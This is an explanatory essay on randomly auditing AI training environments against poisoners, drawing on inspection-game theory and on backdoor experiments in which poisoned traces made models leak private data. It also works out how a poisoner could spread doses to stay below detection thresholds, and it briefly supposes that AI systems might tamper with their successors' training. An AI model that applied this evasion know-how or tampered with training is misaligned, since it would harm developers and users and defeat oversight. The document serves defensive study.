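# Random audits of AI training environments against poisoners who know the sampling rule

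## Poisoned training environments and what a spot check can find

AI developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training environment consists of a set of tasks, the simulated setting in which the model attempts them, and the code that scores the attempts. Developers use thousands of environments and buy many of them from outside companies.

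A poisoned environment is one that someone with access has deliberately altered so that training on it teaches the model something its developer does not want. The poisoner is whoever decides on the alteration. The developer's defence is the audit, a close examination of one environment before training. Few developers can audit every environment, so a natural plan is to pick some at random. How well that works against a poisoner who knows the sampling rule is a problem in the theory of inspection, which began with arms control and later spread to tax enforcement and ticket checks on public transport.

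### Who builds the environments, and how many there are

One environment might be a copy of Excel. The model is given a raw table and told to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the scoring code compares its output with a reference solution. Another might be a code repository with a bug, scored by running the tests. Both examples come from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They note that people in the trade use the word "environment" loosely. A copy of an office application may carry hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a training run that drew 1,000 tasks from a single environment.

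The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published the clearest count of training environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 1,827 environments for general agent work, all written by an AI agent, which contain 4,417 tasks. The company also built tens of thousands of coding environments from software issues on GitHub. Bought environments are harder to count because that market is mostly closed to outsiders. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a typical task costs $200 to $2,000 and a contract runs to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks.

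The sellers include specialist start-ups and older data-labelling firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the backers of one specialist. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor had recently lost Meta as a customer over a breach when it bought the start-up Deeptune in July 2026. The breach was not a known case of poisoning, but an intruder who can read a supplier's files may be able to change them too. Some suppliers sell the same environment to several laboratories because exclusive deals cost four or five times as much, so one alteration could reach several models.

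### What poison could do to a model, and who might plant it

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide the possible damage into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve somebody else. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. So does a steady political slant, because it appears whenever an evaluator asks about politics. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, a particular phrase or context, and then does something harmful such as writing insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a secret loyalty, where a model schemes for an attacker in every situation and needs no trigger, but they thought current models were not yet capable of that. Similarly, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, places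 the potentially catastrophic attacks at the point where AI matches human experts at AI research.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders acting out of conviction, grievance or foreign recruitment. They doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, since ransomware pays better. They also list AI systems that have their own goals and might tamper with their successors' training. This is more plausible when an AI agent writes the environments, as at DeepSeek.

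Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker needs an insider to poison the later stages of training, because developers draw that data largely from private sources. They also think developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open internet. The argument about access applies most directly to environment suppliers, whose employees are already insiders.

### How little poison has worked in experiments

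Two sets of experiments suggest that a small share of poison can be enough, though both are some distance from the case at hand.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, trained agents to play the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround against an opponent from an outside source. The opponent made only legal moves and had no access to the learner's scores or inner workings. With 3% of the training experience corrupted, the learner acquired a hidden habit of playing badly on a signal. In the most successful set-up, a version of Boxing, the signal worked 91.3% of the time, and the learner's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its time signalling. The paper's headline figures of over 90% success and an 80% loss of performance come from this set-up, and the conference abstract accurately calls the 90% a peak. Across all 12 combinations of game,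 learning algorithm and network, success ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%, and in half of them it was below 50%. The study tested small networks on arcade games, and it corrupted the opponent but not the tasks or scoring code.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained small open language models, chiefly Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, to imitate recorded traces of a stronger agent serving customers of an online shop or browsing the web. When the team poisoned the stronger agent's environment, some of its traces were poisoned too, and the smaller models learned from them. In the shop, with 5% of traces poisoned, the trained model leaked private user data in every test task where the trigger appeared. On the web, with 2.3% poisoned, the leak rate was about 92%. Before the poisoned training, the same malicious text already fooled the models 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on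 the web, so the training accounts for only part of these rates, but the increase is still large.

The team also inserted poisoned traces directly into the shop data, about 4,000 traces in all, to see how few would do:

| Poisoned traces | Share of the data | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97% |

With a curve that steep, a poisoner who falls slightly short of the threshold gains almost nothing, and one who reaches it has little reason to add more poison.

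The usual warning signs were missing, and the backdoored models did their normal work about as well as clean ones. Four off-the-shelf screening models mostly failed to detect the poisoned traces. The best of them caught 69% of those in the web data, but 372 remained, more than the 225 that had been enough to produce some leaking in a separate web test. Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the shop model's success rate by about ten percentage points but left the leak rate above 99%.

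These results all come from models of at most 32 billion parameters that learned by imitation. Neither team tested a frontier laboratory's pipeline or corrupted the scoring code of a reinforcement learning environment for a language model, which is the case an auditor of environments would worry about most. The results suggest that a few per cent of poison may be enough, but it would be a mistake to apply the 2.5% figure elsewhere as a threshold, especially as it is a share of traces. The equivalent share of environments depends on what fraction of the traces from each one the poisoner corrupts.

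### The chance that a random sample finds it

Suppose a developer has 2,000 training environments, a little more than DeepSeek's 1,827, and can audit only 100 of them. It picks the 100 at random, with every possible set of 100 equally likely. Suppose also that auditing a poisoned environment always reveals the poison. If a poisoner has altered r of the environments, what is the chance that the audits miss all r?

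Write N for the number of environments and n for the number of audits, and let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(N, n) possible audit lists. A list misses all the poison only if every entry on it comes from the N − r clean environments, and there are C(N − r, n) such lists. So:

chance of missing everything = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Considering the poisoned environments one at a time gives the same number. The first stays off the audit list with probability 1,900/2,000. If it does, the second stays off with probability 1,899/1,999, and so on down to the last. These fractions hardly change, so their product is close to (1 − n/N)^r, which here is 0.95^r. Subtracting the product from one gives the detection probability, the chance that the round of audits finds at least one poisoned environment.

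| Poisoned environments (illustration) | Detection probability, approximate formula | Detection probability, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 40.2% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Finding one poisoned environment is often enough, because it gives the developer a reason to check everything else from the same source. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) makes a similar assumption about arms control, where an identified violator may face much tighter surveillance.

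Auditing one in twenty environments is a strong defence against 50 poisoned environments but close to useless against a single one. Adding more audits helps slowly. In the same illustration, a 95% chance of catching one poisoned environment takes 1,900 audits, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten takes about 517.

Detection can also become less likely as the collection grows. If the developer still audits 100 environments but its collection grows to 20,000, the detection probability depends on how many of them are poisoned. It stays at about 92% if that number grows in proportion, to 500, but drops to about 22% if the poisoner still needs only 50. There is some evidence that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share of the collection, which would make the lower figure closer to the truth. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious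 documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That work concerned text for the first stage of training, so it is only a hint about environments, but it is discouraging for anybody planning to audit a fixed number each year.

### Accidents and opponents

So far we have treated r as a given quantity, which is fair for ordinary defects. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on years of reinforcement learning work, including on Google's Gemini models, to describe what goes wrong in supplied environments. In one example, a simulated sales database returns out-of-date records, and the model learns to avoid the correct workflow. In another, a customer-support environment rewards closing tickets, and the model learns to close them without solving anything. These faults are unintended results of haste and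 poor engineering, and they occur at about the same rate whatever the developer decides to check.

Looking for accidental defects is quality control, and developers already do a lot of it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews each new environment, together with other agents' attempts at its task, for factual errors, mismatches between task and scoring, and ways to cheat. Sampling suits this work well. In the running illustration, 100 clean audits would give the developer 95% confidence that fewer than 58 of the 2,000 environments are bad. A defect rate below 3% may be good enough if the concern is sloppy workmanship.

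That statement is just as valid statistically when somebody has planted the defects, but it is less reassuring. A poisoner who needs ten bad environments can stay well below a ceiling of 57, and Boisvert and colleagues got their 97% leak rate by poisoning less than 3% of traces.

Inspection theory covers the search for planted defects. Its basic model, the inspection game, has an inspector with limited resources checking whether another party keeps to the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of treaty verification. He writes that the inspector must assume the other side carries out any violation strategically. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, similarly distinguish inspection from ordinary statistics because the inspected party can manipulate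 the data that the inspector is testing. Avenhaus also describes Munich's public transport authority, which was losing money on its ticket inspectors. He thought one likely reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking. In that case, the inspections could have failed even if the authority had chosen the right share of passengers to check.

Inspections find accidental violations as well as deliberate ones. Some Munich passengers had left their monthly pass at home, and Avenhaus reports that allowing for them changes the results very little. Accidents may be harder to account for in training environments, because a scoring check that someone weakened on purpose can look just like one that a contractor wrote badly.

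A poisoner chooses how many environments to alter, so the rows of the table are the poisoner's options instead of outcomes that occur by chance. A poisoner who needs to alter only ten environments will not alter 50, and the 92% in the table then describes an attack that nobody makes. The poisoner also chooses which environments to alter. If the developer's sampling rule, meaning the probabilities with which it selects environments for audit, makes audits less likely for a trusted supplier, the poisoner will alter that supplier's environments. The detection formula still works once r, the number of altered environments, is known, but the developer cannot get r from past defect rates. It has to derive r by weighing what the poisoner would gain from altering one more environment against what the poisoner would lose if caught.

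## Setting up the game: what each side wants and what the poisoner knows

The ticket inspections in Munich are a good place to see how this weighing works, because the game has only two players with two options each. A passenger buys a ticket or rides without one, and the transport authority checks that passenger or doesn't. Let f be the fare, b the fine and e the cost of one check. The fine is larger than both the fare and the cost of a check. Avenhaus gives the two sides these payoffs:

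| | Passenger pays | Passenger rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Authority checks | authority f − e, passenger −f | authority b − e, passenger −b |
| Authority does not check | authority f, passenger −f | authority 0, passenger 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If passengers always pay, checking wastes money, so the authority stops. Passengers then stop paying, which makes checking profitable again, and once checks are certain, passengers go back to paying. The only stable outcome is a pair of probabilities, one for paying and one for checking, at which neither side can gain by changing its own. This is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

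A passenger who expects a check with probability p loses the fare f by paying and an average of p × b by riding free, where b is the fine. These losses are equal when p = f/b. A check costs the authority e and brings in b when it catches a fare-dodger, so the authority breaks even when a share e/b of passengers ride free. For example, with a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and a cost of 60 cents per check, both conditions hold when the authority checks 5% of passengers and 1% ride free.

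A higher fare leads to more checks but does not change the share of people who dodge it, which stays at e/b, because each side's behaviour depends on what the other side stands to win or lose. For the same reason, in games where the inspector does not keep the fine, a heavier penalty makes the inspector check less often and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties".

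In theory the fines should have paid for the inspectors, but in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half the cost. This was despite the authority checking roughly the right share of passengers, by Avenhaus's calculation. Avenhaus blames the shortfall partly on the regular dodgers who recognised the inspectors, and partly on the inspectors not taking enough account of differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. Half the expected income means that the checks caught half as many dodgers as the theory predicts, but not necessarily that half as many were on the trains. Likewise, a run of clean audits need not mean that there is little poison in the training environments.

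### When the threat of an audit is enough

No fine makes up for a poisoned model, so Avenhaus's second game, about a state that has signed an arms control treaty, fits a developer better than the one about a transport authority. Applied to training environments, this game gives both sides zero if nobody poisons anything. If poison gets through, the poisoner gains d and the developer loses c. If an audit finds it, the poisoner loses b and the developer loses a, which is less than c. The loss b now covers everything the poisoner suffers on being found out, and none of it goes to the developer.

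Let β be the probability that a round of audits misses the poison. A poisoner can then expect to gain d × β − b × (1 − β). This is negative, and honesty is the better choice, when

β < b / (b + d)

The same condition can be written as d/b < (1 − β)/β, which limits how tempting an attack can be before the audits stop deterring it. For the developer with 2,000 environments and 100 audits, the approximate detection probabilities give the following limits.

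| Poisoned environments (illustration) | Detection probability | Audits deter the attack if d/b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 12 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 168 |

A 40% chance of detection deters only a poisoner who would lose at least about 1.5 times as much from exposure as they would gain from success. At 92%, the audits deter even a poisoner whose gain would be eleven times the loss.

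The size of b depends on who the poisoner is. A supplier that poisons its own product risks its contracts and probably its existence, while an employee acting alone risks a job and perhaps prison, and cares little about the contracts. The developer can try to increase b. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies an auditor who chooses both the severity of punishment and the probability of auditing each target. Its main example is a hospital checking whether staff have looked at patients' records improperly. Harsh punishment hurts the hospital even when nobody is caught, because people who work in fear are less productive. Contracts with ruinous penalties for sabotage would probably have a similar drawback, since honest suppliers would charge more to sign them or refuse.

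For some poisoners, b is close to zero whatever the contract says. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were the most likely attackers, and an intelligence service that has recruited somebody at a supplier may lose only that recruit when an audit finds the poison. Suppose that loss is a hundredth of what the service hoped to gain. The detection probability must then exceed 99% to deter it, which takes about 740 audits instead of 100 against ten poisoned environments (again an illustration). If b is exactly zero, only certain detection works. The recruit may still fear prison, so penalties can make recruitment harder, but relying on that would be unwise.

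Audits are still useful against a poisoner with nothing to lose, because they can remove the poison. The developer's expected loss from an attack is a × (1 − β) + c × β, where β is the chance that the audits miss the attack, and a and c are the losses from a detected and an undetected attack. In arms control a is substantial, since a violated treaty is in trouble even if the inspectors notice. A developer that finds poison before training loses only some time and the price of some environments, so a is small. In the illustration, 100 audits then avert about 40% of the damage from an attack with ten poisoned environments, provided that one discovery leads the developer to find or discard the other nine. An audit after training would avert much less, because the model would already have learned from the poison. Against this kind of poisoner, the developer should make β as small as it can and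 ignore penalties.

### Honest bugs and false accusations

In the game so far, an audit that finds nothing wrong does no harm. But honest bugs are common in training environments, and an auditor will sometimes mistake one for sabotage. Avenhaus adds such false alarms to the treaty game. Let α be the probability that the auditor accuses an honest supplier in a round of audits, g the supplier's loss from the accusation, and h the developer's loss from it.

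False alarms weaken deterrence a little because an honest supplier now expects to lose g × α, which reduces its gain from staying honest. Deterrence now requires a miss probability below (b − gα)/(b + d) instead of b/(b + d). False alarms have a larger effect on the developer. If every supplier is honest, audits produce only false accusations, so the developer would do better to stop auditing. Poisoning would then carry no risk, so universal honesty is no longer an equilibrium, even when audits would deter poisoning if the developer were certain to carry them out.

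In the equilibrium that replaces it, the supplier poisons with a probability x given by

1/x = 1 + [(c − a) / h] × [(1 − β) / α]

Suppose that missing poison rather than catching it does the developer 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that a round of audits has a 40% chance of finding any poison present. Suppose also that each audit of an honest environment has a 1% chance of ending in an accusation. Over 100 audits, α, the chance of at least one false accusation, is then 63%, and x is about 1.6%. If the false accusation rate is instead 0.1% per audit, α drops to about 10% and x to about 0.24%. These figures are illustrative, and they assume the poisoner has enough to lose that it would be deterred if auditing were certain. In this model, getting better at telling bugs from sabotage reduces sabotage, because fewer false accusations make the developer willing to keep auditing at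 a lower level of suspicion.

Avenhaus then changes the rules so that honesty is an equilibrium again. The inspector now always inspects and chooses how suspicious to be. A more suspicious inspector catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so β falls as α rises. The inspector credibly announces its choice before the other side acts.

At some false-alarm rate α₀, the inspected party does equally well by complying and by cheating. It does better by cheating if the rate is lower and by complying if it is higher, but raising the rate above α₀ only produces more false alarms. The inspector therefore does best to choose exactly α₀, and Avenhaus shows that compliance is then an equilibrium, even though the inspected party is indifferent. The inspector still loses h × α₀ on average in every round to false accusations, which for a developer would mean some disputes with honest suppliers.

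### What the developer gains by committing itself

Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership, or Stackelberg commitment, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move before their competitors. It suits inspections because, as Maschler (1966) pointed out in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, an inspector can announce the probabilities with which it will inspect, but the other side has already promised to behave, so it cannot openly threaten to cheat. Similarly, a supplier cannot tell its customer what share of its environments it will poison.

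*Recursive Inspection Games* derives the result for any two-by-two game with the circular incentives described above, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to cheating at the equilibrium inspection rate. The inspector commits to the same inspection probability it would have used without an announcement, and the other side, which would otherwise cheat some of the time, always complies. The other side is indifferent between the two at that probability, but compliance is the only stable outcome because the inspector could make it the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often.

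Committing to an audit rate can greatly reduce the developer's losses. Take a single environment and a poisoner who would lose 19 times as much if discovered as it would gain if it succeeded. At an audit probability of 5%, the rate in the running illustration, this poisoner is indifferent between attacking and staying honest. Suppose the developer loses 1 unit when it audits an honest environment, 5 units in all when an audit catches poison, and 100 units when it misses poison. Without commitment, the poisoner attacks with a probability of 1 in 96 in equilibrium, and the developer loses 1.04 units on average. If the developer commits to an audit rate slightly above 5%, the poisoner stays honest and the developer loses an average of about 0.05 units, all from auditing.

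The same calculation for Munich shows no gain from commitment. With Avenhaus's payoffs, the authority's average income per passenger is f × (1 − e/b) with or without commitment, because the fines exactly replace the missing fares. Commitment is valuable to a developer because catching a poisoner does not make up for the harm from the poison that got through.

A real poisoner who is indifferent between two options may not choose the one the auditor prefers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for the pessimistic case, in which an indifferent agent chooses the option that is worse for the auditor. It leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem, which is a limitation here because auditors of training environments will make mistakes.

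A harder problem is making the commitment believable. If it deters poisoners, the audits find nothing, and somebody at the developer will eventually propose spending the money elsewhere. *Recursive Inspection Games* notes that an inspector without the power to commit would stop inspecting once the other side behaved. It describes a "roulette wheel" that decides with a verifiable probability whether an inspection takes place. A developer could make audits harder to skip quietly by writing a minimum number into its contracts or paying an outside firm in advance to carry them out. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, likewise assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures, and find that compliance follows under reasonable assumptions even with false alarms.

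Suppliers may take offence at an audit plan that treats them as potential saboteurs. Avenhaus heard the same complaint from arms control officials, who disliked analysts assuming that a state might break a treaty it had ratified. He answered that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a violator would gain.

### Whether to assume that the poisoner knows the rule

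Committing to a sampling rule deters only people who have heard of it. But a poisoner who can't be deterred may also learn the rule and use it to decide where to put the poison. The auditor therefore has to decide whether to plan as though the rule were known and, separately, whether to publish it.

Planning for a knowledgeable attacker is standard in Stackelberg security games, a branch of game theory. A defender assigns a limited number of guards, patrols or inspections to targets at random, with chosen probabilities. The attacker picks a target knowing those probabilities but not where the guards will be that day. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the US Federal Air Marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport among the users of such models. Similarly, a poisoner of training environments knows the sampling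 rule but not which environments will be sampled, and keeping that selection hidden is a separate task.

Blocki and colleagues argue that audit mechanisms, like cryptographic algorithms, should be designed to work even if the adversary knows them. A method that is safe only while it is secret fails completely when it leaks, and an adversary may work out an audit strategy by watching it. That seems realistic for training environments. A supplier that delivers hundreds of them will notice which ones lead to detailed questions, and its employees talk to, and sometimes go to work for, the developers they supply.

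The developer faces a difficulty if the poisoner knows less than the developer assumed. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked whether a defender who plans for an attacker who can observe the defender's strategy loses anything when the attacker has not observed it. When the attacker strikes one target, the defender usually loses nothing. The proof requires a condition on how guards can be assigned, which audits satisfy because each one covers a single environment. The proof no longer works when the attacker can strike several targets at once, as a poisoner who alters ten environments does. In a relatively large number of the multi-target games they tested, the strategy a defender would commit to against an observant attacker was not an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who could not observe it.

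The poisoner's knowledge of the rule is a less serious problem for the developer than it looks, because the developer can choose the rule that maximises the worst-case detection probability. This is the probability of detecting a given amount of poison when the poisoner has placed it where it is least likely to be found. A poisoner who doesn't know the rule may choose that placement by chance but cannot find a better one. The developer may have passed up a rule that would have done better against an ignorant poisoner, but its detection probability won't fall below the worst case, whatever the poisoner knows.

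### The case for vagueness

Whether to publish the sampling rule is still an open question, and there are respectable arguments for keeping it secret. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a police station guards three districts. Two are worth 12 points each to an attacker, and the third is worth 2. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. If the police reveal their strength on a two-patrol day, their best plan still lets the attacker expect to gain 1.5 points, and the police expect to lose the same amount. If they always hide the second patrol, the attacker sees only one and goes to one of the valuable districts. Both of those are fully guarded on a two-patrol day, so the police lose nothing. On one-patrol days they expect to lose 6 points either way.

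The result depends on the payoffs. When Guo and colleagues gave the police 8 points for stopping an attack on the third district, openness earned the police 0.5 points and secrecy earned them 0. They prove that secrecy never does worse than commitment in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and conclude that secrecy is generally better in games that are close to zero-sum.

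This applies to the two kinds of poisoner. The contest with a state that has nothing to lose is nearly zero-sum, because the state gains from the damage to the developer and exposure hurts neither side much. The contest with an employee who fears prison is far from zero-sum, because both sides would prefer no attack to a failed one. Publishing the rule helps against the employee, and hiding the size of the audit budget may help against the state. But the example assumes that the attacker cannot find out how many patrols there are, and a state with someone inside the developer might be able to learn the size of the audit budget.

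Another argument for vagueness comes from insurance. In *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2013) observe that insurers publish little about how they detect false claims, although earlier theory had recommended credibly announcing thorough audits. They show that uncertainty can deter people who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds. An insurer that announces its audit strategy loses this deterrent. Ordinary policyholders may well be averse to ambiguity, but this is much less safe to assume of a professional who can first test the defences with a few harmless irregularities.

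According to Tan and Yim (2011), the US Internal Revenue Service publishes how often it audits each income class but resists demands to explain what makes an audit more likely. They ran an experiment to test whether disclosing such details can reduce compliance. Accounting research offers some support for openness. The University of Alabama's *Auditors Can Prevent Fraud Just by Tipping Their Hand* describes research in which auditors may be able to prevent fraud by signalling how they plan to conduct a strategic audit. That research concerns financial fraud, and how far it applies to sabotage is unclear.

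A developer should probably plan as if the whole rule were public and publish a guaranteed minimum, such as auditing at least one environment in twenty from every supplier. It can keep any further audits secret. In the model of Guo and colleagues, the defender can likewise show fewer patrols than it has, but never more. If the extra audits leak, the developer still has the protection it planned on, whereas a developer that relied on secrecy for its basic protection could lose it.

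### What game theorists have worked out for AI

Kim and colleagues come closest to proposing this kind of game for AI training. Developers shape a model's behaviour using preference data, which records human judgements about which of two answers is better. Kim and colleagues consider the risk that some of the people making those judgements may be malicious, and cite earlier work in which poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough to shift a model's outputs.

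Kim and colleagues propose a game in which the attacker chooses which data to corrupt so as to pull the model as far as possible from its developer's stated principles. The defender has limited resources and commits to an auditing policy in advance. Kim and colleagues admit that an attacker will rarely see the whole policy, but point out that it can often learn which samples or annotators the developer tends to recheck. They therefore treat full knowledge as a "conservative design principle". A policy that survives partial leaks ought to do at least as well when less has leaked. They recommend random audits, extra attention to the data that most influence the model, and comparisons between annotators. They also suggest using weaker language models as cheap auditors, but warn that these may miss subtle corruption.

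The proposal is a sketch that does not put numbers on the payoffs or calculate an optimal policy. Kim and colleagues explain that this would be hard because the developer would have to estimate how much each corrupted item harms the finished model, using noisy data that change over time, when annotators may be working together. A game for training environments has the same problem, because c and d depend on what a given amount of poison does to a frontier model. The experiments on small models described earlier give only a rough idea of that effect.

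No published work appears to have solved an inspection game for poisoned training environments. Several papers from 2026 solve related problems:

- *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* treats the training of two models as an inspection game. One model solves problems, the other audits its work, and the developer sets the rewards for both. The possible cheat is the model in training, and the training material is taken as sound.
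- *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) considers a company that has to remove certain people's data from a trained model and may do so half-heartedly. The auditor collects fines and pays for inspections, much like the authority in Munich, and knows the relevant properties of the model.
- *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the game to data-protection audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits.

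The data-protection game looks most like the present problem, because the company decides how many of its controls to leave faulty. But each faulty control is a separate failing with its own chance of discovery, while poisoned environments work in combination. A poisoner may need ten of them to get any effect, and the discovery of one can make the other nine useless.

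## Working out where the poisoner will put the poison: a few environments or many

A poisoner who needs ten poisoned environments might manage with five if each carried twice as much poison, or with twenty if each carried half as much. The calculations so far ignored this choice because they assumed that auditors always detect poison in the environments they check. In practice, heavily altered environments are easier to recognise than lightly altered ones.

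Let M be the total amount of poison the attack needs, measured, for example, by the number of tasks with corrupted scoring. A poisoner who spreads it evenly over r environments puts a dose of M/r in each. If r is small, the audits will probably miss every poisoned environment. They will probably include at least one if r is large, but the auditor may not notice the smaller dose there. The poisoner wants the r that makes detection least likely overall.

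Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not diverted plutonium or uranium from civilian use. A state that wants enough for one bomb can empty a few containers or take a little from many.

### Combining selection and identification

The IAEA's formula, as Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set it out, multiplies two chances. One is the chance that a random sample contains exactly i of the r altered items. With N items and n audits, it is

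P(i) = C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n)

The other is the identification probability q, the chance that an audit recognises the alteration in an item it examines. The inspectors miss everything if they fail to recognise all i of the altered items in their sample, so

chance of missing everything = sum over i of P(i) × (1 − q)^i

When q is 1, only the i = 0 term remains, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for perfect audits. The IAEA's full version allows up to three measurement methods, each with its own sample size and identification probability.

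For the IAEA, q usually comes from measurement error. The inspector raises an alarm if an item measures more than three standard deviations below its declared contents. If exactly that much is missing, the alarm goes off half the time, and less often than that if less is missing.

Both P(i) and q depend on r, because a larger r means a smaller dose. The worst-case detection probability is the minimum over every r the diverter can choose, from the fewest items that hold enough material up to all the items. The detection probability can fall, rise and fall again as r grows, so Bevill and colleagues calculate it for many values of r and take the lowest.

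### A rule of thumb for the poisoner's choice

When the developer audits only a small share of its environments, a simpler formula is accurate enough. Write x for the dose and q(x) for the chance that an audit recognises it. Each poisoned environment then escapes with a probability of about 1 − (n/N) × q(x), and there are M/x of them. So

chance of missing everything ≈ (1 − (n/N) × q(x))^(M/x) ≈ exp(−(n/N) × M × q(x)/x)

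The poisoner can't change the audit rate n/N or the requirement M, so their best response is to choose the dose x that minimizes q(x)/x, the chance of recognition per unit of poison. On a graph of q against x, this is the point on the curve where a straight line from the origin is least steep.

For example, suppose each of the developer's 2,000 environments has 100 tasks and the poisoner needs 400 tasks with corrupted scoring. The poisoner could corrupt one task in each of 400 environments, every task in four environments, or something in between. The table gives the detection probability for 100 audits of four kinds.

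| Corrupted tasks in each environment (illustration) | Poisoned environments | Audit catches any dose | Auditor reads 10 of the 100 tasks | q = (x/100)² | Audit catches 30 tasks or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | over 99.9% | 87% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 40 | 87% | 75% | 2% | 0% |
| 29 | 14 | 51% | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| 100 | 4 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

If audits are perfect, the poisoner should concentrate the poison in a few environments, because smaller doses are no harder to detect and spreading them gives the audit more poisoned environments to hit. The same is true when the auditor reads ten tasks chosen at random, because the chance of detection, q, rises quickly with the dose and then levels off. In an environment of 100 tasks, the auditor has a 10% chance of reading a single corrupted task. If ten tasks are corrupted, the chance of reading at least one is 67%, which is less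 than ten times as high. Doubling the dose less than doubles the risk, so the poisoner does better to keep adding poison to the same environment.

Spreading the poison thinly across many environments works better for the poisoner when q stays close to zero at small doses and rises steeply at larger ones, as in the column where q is the square of the corrupted share. Many automated checks probably behave like this. For example, a program that compares an environment's average scores with those of similar environments will not detect one bad task in a hundred. When a check has a sharp threshold, any dose below it is safe for the poisoner, and a poisoner who wants to alter as few environments as possible will choose a dose just below it.

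The auditor in the ten-task column reads 1,000 tasks, ten in each of 100 environments. If the auditor instead drew 1,000 tasks at random from all 200,000, the detection probability would be about 87% wherever the poisoner had put the 400 corrupted ones, compared with a worst case of 19% before. The real gain would be smaller, because an auditor has to learn how an environment works before judging even one of its tasks. Sabotage may also show only as a pattern across tasks, since one badly scored task looks like an honest bug. Even so, a developer that reads tasks in batches should check whether it could read fewer in each environment and visit more environments.

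### Spent nuclear fuel and the 28th pin

*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, by Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), works through a case where an intermediate dose is best. A reactor's cooling pond holds 2,500 used fuel assemblies. Each is a bundle of 96 pins that together contain 2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so a diverter needs 384 pins, as many as four assemblies hold.

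The inspectors have three instruments. A simple viewing device picks up the glow of used fuel under water in about three seconds, but it detects a falsified assembly only if all the pins are missing. A digital version takes a minute and detects falsification once 30% of the pins are missing, which is 29 pins here. A gamma-ray scanner detects a single missing pin but takes seven minutes, including the time to lift the assembly into it.

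Suppose the inspectors check 10 assemblies with the viewing device, 65 with the digital camera and 25 with the scanner. The formula then gives these detection probabilities:

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Measurements that could notice | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 17% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

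The diverter does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, the largest number per assembly that the camera can't detect. Taking one more pin from each would triple the chance of being caught. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, simulated the same inspection thousands of times and found that the chance of being caught was lowest at the same point. They point out that emptying a few assemblies, or taking one pin from each of many, is sometimes, but not generally, the diverter's best plan.

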